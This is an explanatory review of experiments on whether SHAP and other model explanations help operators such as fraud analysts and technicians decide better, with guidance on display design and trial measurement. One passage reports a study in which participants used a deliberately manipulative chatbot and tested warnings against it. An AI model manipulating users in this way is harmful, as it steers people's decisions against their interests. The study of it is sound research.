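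The content of an explanation also matters. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues kept the display the same and changed only the values, yet clarity and confidence varied considerably. The investors and property experts moved in the direction of the values they saw. People seem to take in the most prominent parts of an explanation, especially those that match what they already think, without using them to check the prediction.

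Explanations may also help only when they make a model's errors easy to spot. If a forest predicts that a machine will fail mainly because of its repair-order number, a technician can see at once that something is wrong. But if a forest flags a payment because of its size and destination, the analyst still has to find out whether the customer really made it. The SHAP values refer to facts the analyst could already see, and they look equally sensible for a fraud and for an unusual but honest purchase.

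This account fits the fraud studies and the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, in which the forest used only five features and participants could see them all. It also fits the security experiment, where narrowing down dozens of features saved real work. None of these researchers varied only how hard the errors were to check, so the account is plausible but untested by these studies.

The experiments may have been too small to detect a useful effect. If decisions are independent, an experiment needs about 1,500 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. Amarasinghe and colleagues had 500 per condition, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had about 415. An improvement of two or three percentage points could be worth a lot to a large merchant, but neither study could have reliably detected it. Low power is a weaker explanation for the result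 of the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which ruled out a difference of more than five points, and it cannot explain why Bauer and colleagues found significant harm.

The participants may also have lacked the expertise to notice when an explanation was wrong. Most were students or online workers, and the experiments with fraud data involved only three to five professionals. Those professionals did not benefit measurably either, but they were too few to represent their profession.

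Participants in these studies also used the explanations only briefly. Over months, an operator who learns how each case turned out might come to recognise the kinds of explanation that accompany false alarms. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants became faster with practice but no more accurate. However, they each reviewed only about 100 cases, far fewer than a fraud analyst would review in regular use.

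## Designing the display and testing it with operators

The experiments give little reason to expect that a SHAP plot will improve operators' decisions by itself. A developer who still wants to show explanations should find out who needs them, choose a display that answers those people's questions, and test it against showing only the prediction.

### Who needs the explanation

Developers want to know whether a forest has learned something meaningless, and they can spend an afternoon studying plots of thousands of cases. Operators use the same forest to help them decide a single case, often in only a minute or two.

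*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matches common questions about a model with methods for answering them. Technicians can use SHAP values to answer only one of the questions they might ask.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Has the forest learned something meaningless? | summary plots and tests on later data |
| Why did it flag this machine? | SHAP values for this machine |
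| What would it predict if the vibration were normal? | the forest's output for the changed reading |
| What would have to change to end the alarm? | a similar case without an alarm |
| How often are alarms like this right? | the record of past alarms |

Watching a few operators at work takes little effort and shows which questions they ask. If they mostly want to know how often such alarms are right, SHAP values won't help them. Cases that nobody reviews need no explanation, and skipping those explanations saves computing time.

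### Features, wording and normal ranges

A short list of features is a sensible start. In the security experiment by Singh and colleagues, people classified alerts much better when they saw only selected features, although that experiment varied the data on the screen, not the number of SHAP bars. The list should still account for the whole prediction, so it should end with a row that combines the remaining features, such as "28 other readings: −0.06", which operators can expand.

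The display should use the words operators use at work. "vib_rms_2 = 7.1: +0.24" means little to most technicians. A better version would be "Vibration is 7.1 mm/s (usual range 2.0 to 4.5). This adds 24 percentage points to the estimated risk, compared with all machines this month." Developers can take the usual range from healthy machines in the background data. The range gives the technician a fact to check. It also shows when a normal reading contributes a lot, which can happen in a forest because features interact.

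The evidence for such wording is indirect. Doctors in the blood-product trial accepted more advice when a clinical interpretation accompanied the SHAP values, but the trial did not separate right advice from wrong. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) cites an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which people preferred visual explanations to text but performed significantly worse with the visual ones. In the paper's own experiment, 380 people adjusted prices with an AI system that explained its advice in sentences. These explanations did not change people's trust and increased their reliance only for some decisions. Whether people had to raise or lower a price mattered more.

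How strongly the system words its advice can also affect operators' decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to mental-health emergencies. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. For a technician, the equivalent flag would be "unusually high risk of failure" instead of the instruction "stop this machine". But the softer wording may also make technicians less likely to follow good advice.

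Some displays add similar past cases to the list of features. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw only feature contributions. They were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

### Probabilities and error rates

A forest's probability indicates how confident the model is, and showing it to operators may help them more than showing explanations. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) describes three earlier experiments in which showing the model's confidence improved people's accuracy at least as much as showing explanations did. In Papantonis and Belle's own study, 112 crowd workers predicted salaries with advice from a boosted-tree model. Showing the model's confidence was enough to improve the workers' accuracy, while explanations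 improved their understanding of the model.

Other results are less favourable. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with AI advice. Explanations with confidence scores made them better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice.

Before showing operators a probability, developers should compare the forest's scores with how often machines actually failed. If only 70 of 100 machines with a score near 0.9 failed, the screen should show 70% for machines with that score. Because the SHAP values still add up to the original score, developers have to explain on the screen why the two numbers differ, or show only the direction and rough size of each contribution.

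Error rates are most useful when they reveal a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model. Suppose 36 of 40 recent alarms were right, and three of the four false ones came within a day of maintenance. A technician who knows that alarms soon after maintenance are often false can judge when to be suspicious, which the overall figure of 90% right doesn't make possible.

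### Counterfactual ranges

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would change the prediction. A point counterfactual gives one example, such as "no alarm at 78 degrees". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "no alarm at any temperature up to 80 degrees".

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation. Their 236 participants estimated house prices after seeing a model's prediction. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. The groups with the other two explanations also did better, but not significantly (p-values of 0.16 and 0.08). The three kinds did not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not establish Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are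 clearly superior.

None of the explanations made participants better at predicting the model's output for new houses. When participants could either let the model estimate a house's price or estimate it themselves, the interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants' own estimates tended to be less accurate than the model's, so relying on it more was mostly useful here, though it could have done harm with a worse model.

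Developers can use the forest's response curve for a single feature to find the range of values at which the forest raises an alarm. The display should leave out values that no real machine could have. It should also make clear that this range applies only to the alarm, since cooling the machine may end the alarm without preventing the failure.

### Dashboards and conversations

Developers can let operators explore several explanations instead of choosing one for them. He and colleagues tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also use five explanation methods, including SHAP values and a what-if tool, through a dashboard or a chat. One scripted chat steered people towards the features they had given as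 reasons for their own answers, and another used an agent based on GPT-4.

| Display | Switched to right advice after a wrong answer | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| scripted chat about the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
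| chat with a GPT-4 agent | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four displays made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. Only the ordinary scripted chat made them significantly more likely to switch to correct advice, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. People who talked to the GPT-4 agent took almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice, and they kept one in nine of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. They also understood less about which features influenced the model than people who used the other explanation displays.

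Because every display combined SHAP values with four other methods, the experiment does not show what SHAP contributed. A newer language model might explain the predictions more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive. A chat probably suits developers, who have time to check its answers, better than operators with a queue of alerts.

### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgement. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The researchers made the AI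 wrong in a quarter of the cases.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with forcing, compared with 8% without. People with no AI found it in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

Accuracy over all cases hardly changed (57% with forcing and 56% without). Since the AI was right in three quarters of the cases, these figures imply that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. People resisted wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from forcing than others did. Every AI design included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped.

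Later experiments support asking people for their own answer before showing them a recommendation, with some exceptions. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios either before or after seeing a recommendation. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and for these, judging first multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.91, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 66%.

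When the recommendation was good, judging first made no significant difference to accuracy, but the experiment could have missed a real loss. If someone would be right 80% of the time when they saw a good recommendation first, the confidence interval for their accuracy when judging first runs from 71% to 82%. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found a similar pattern in legal judgements. People judged more accurately before seeing wrong AI support than after seeing it. When the support was right, the order made no significant difference in the larger of the two experiments.

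Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the effect of biased advice on decisions about mental-health emergencies. In the paper's own trial, 150 people used a manipulative chatbot to plan a trip and a presentation. A warning at the right moment reduced how often participants followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%, but a warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. With only 30 people per group, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

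Of these options, asking operators for their own answer before showing the model's advice has the best evidence for settings where wrong advice has serious consequences. It takes time and annoys operators, so a fraud team might use it only for large payments.

### Replacing the forest with a readable model

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should choose a model people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong or leave something out. Rudin also argued that, when the data are tables of meaningful features, careful work often produces a readable model about as accurate as a complex one.

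Part of this criticism does not apply to SHAP values, because they divide up the forest's actual output exactly instead of using an approximate model. But one number per feature does not show how that output would change if an input changed. An operator can work that out by hand with a points score.

A readable model may perform worse than a random forest. In Tolay's network data, a single tree raised four times as many false alarms as the forest, and with a maximum depth of 20, the tree was hardly readable either. Lundberg and colleagues wrote in their 2019 paper that simple models can also mislead. In their simulations, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant features when the true relationships were not linear.

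A readable model also helps only if people interpret it correctly. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, some of the data scientists worked with a generalised additive model, but most of the 11 participants missed each planted fault.

The dispute is partly about how much accuracy a readable model loses, which developers can measure by training a points score or an additive model on the same data as the forest. They can then compare the models on later cases, weighting mistakes by their actual consequences. The readable model is the better choice if the difference is small, but the forest may be worth keeping, even with imperfect explanations, if it prevents many serious errors.

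### Measuring reliance in both directions

A test of the display has to separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this. Both require operators to answer first, then see the advice, and then give a final answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

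Both measures leave out cases where the operator and the model agree from the start.

Suppose an operator and a model judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model is right in 20, only the operator is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. We assume that the operator keeps their answer whenever the model agrees with it.

| | Cases | Right at the end, prediction only | Right at the end, with explanations |
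|---|---|---|---|
| both right at first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| only the model right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| only the operator right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **total** | **100** | **79** | **80** |
| **relative AI reliance** | | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **relative self-reliance** | | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Operators alone would get 70 right and the model alone 80. The explanations make operators rely on the model considerably more but produce only one more right answer, because operators switch to right advice three more times and to wrong advice two more times. Together, the operators and the model are exactly as accurate as the model alone. They would get 90 right if the operators always judged correctly when to switch.

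The two measures can also be used to judge whether the change is worth having. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as ignoring right advice, the explanations prevent three units of harm but cause four, so the change is not worth having.

Real experiments often show a similar trade-off. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews, with or without LIME explanations of the model's advice. Relative AI reliance rose from 30% without explanations to 39% with them, while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). Final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, not a significant difference, and average trust stayed about the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But they increased agreement with right and wrong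 advice about equally, so they did not help people distinguish between the two.

### Running the trial

A useful trial needs four things:

- A control group that sees the prediction without the explanation. If the operators currently work without a model, a second control group should see neither.
- Enough cases in which the model is wrong.
- Real operators doing their usual work.
- A measure of success that the team fixes before it sees any results, such as money lost per 1,000 payments, together with the smallest improvement that would justify the display.

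The second requirement affects the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 0.40 to 0.20, a trial needs about 80 cases per condition in which the operator starts out right and the model is wrong. In the worked example, getting those 80 takes 800 ordinary cases per condition, or 320 if the model is wrong in half of the trial cases. These figures assume independent decisions, so a trial in which a few operators each judge many cases needs more cases.

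Adding cases that the model gets wrong makes the trial's raw accuracy misleading. Suppose the worked example had 15 cases in which only the model was right and 15 in which only the operator was right. With the same two reliance rates, operators would get about 77.3 cases right without explanations and 76.5 with them, so the small benefit would become a small loss. Developers should therefore measure the two rates in the trial and apply them to the mix of cases that operators see at work.

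Students and crowd workers are poor substitutes for operators. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and seven only simulated the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), crowd workers who saw wrong AI labels gave wrong answers 75.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for tutors. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasons, so a trial with crowd workers could also misjudge how much one display improves on another.

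Asking for a first answer can change the result, because it is one of the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance. If operators will see the prediction immediately in their normal work, part of the trial should show it immediately too. That part cannot measure the two kinds of reliance, but it can measure how often people give a wrong final answer when the model is wrong.

A short trial also can't show what happens once operators know the display well. After introducing the display, the team can hide the explanation in a random tenth of cases and keep comparing decisions made with and without it as the true outcomes arrive.
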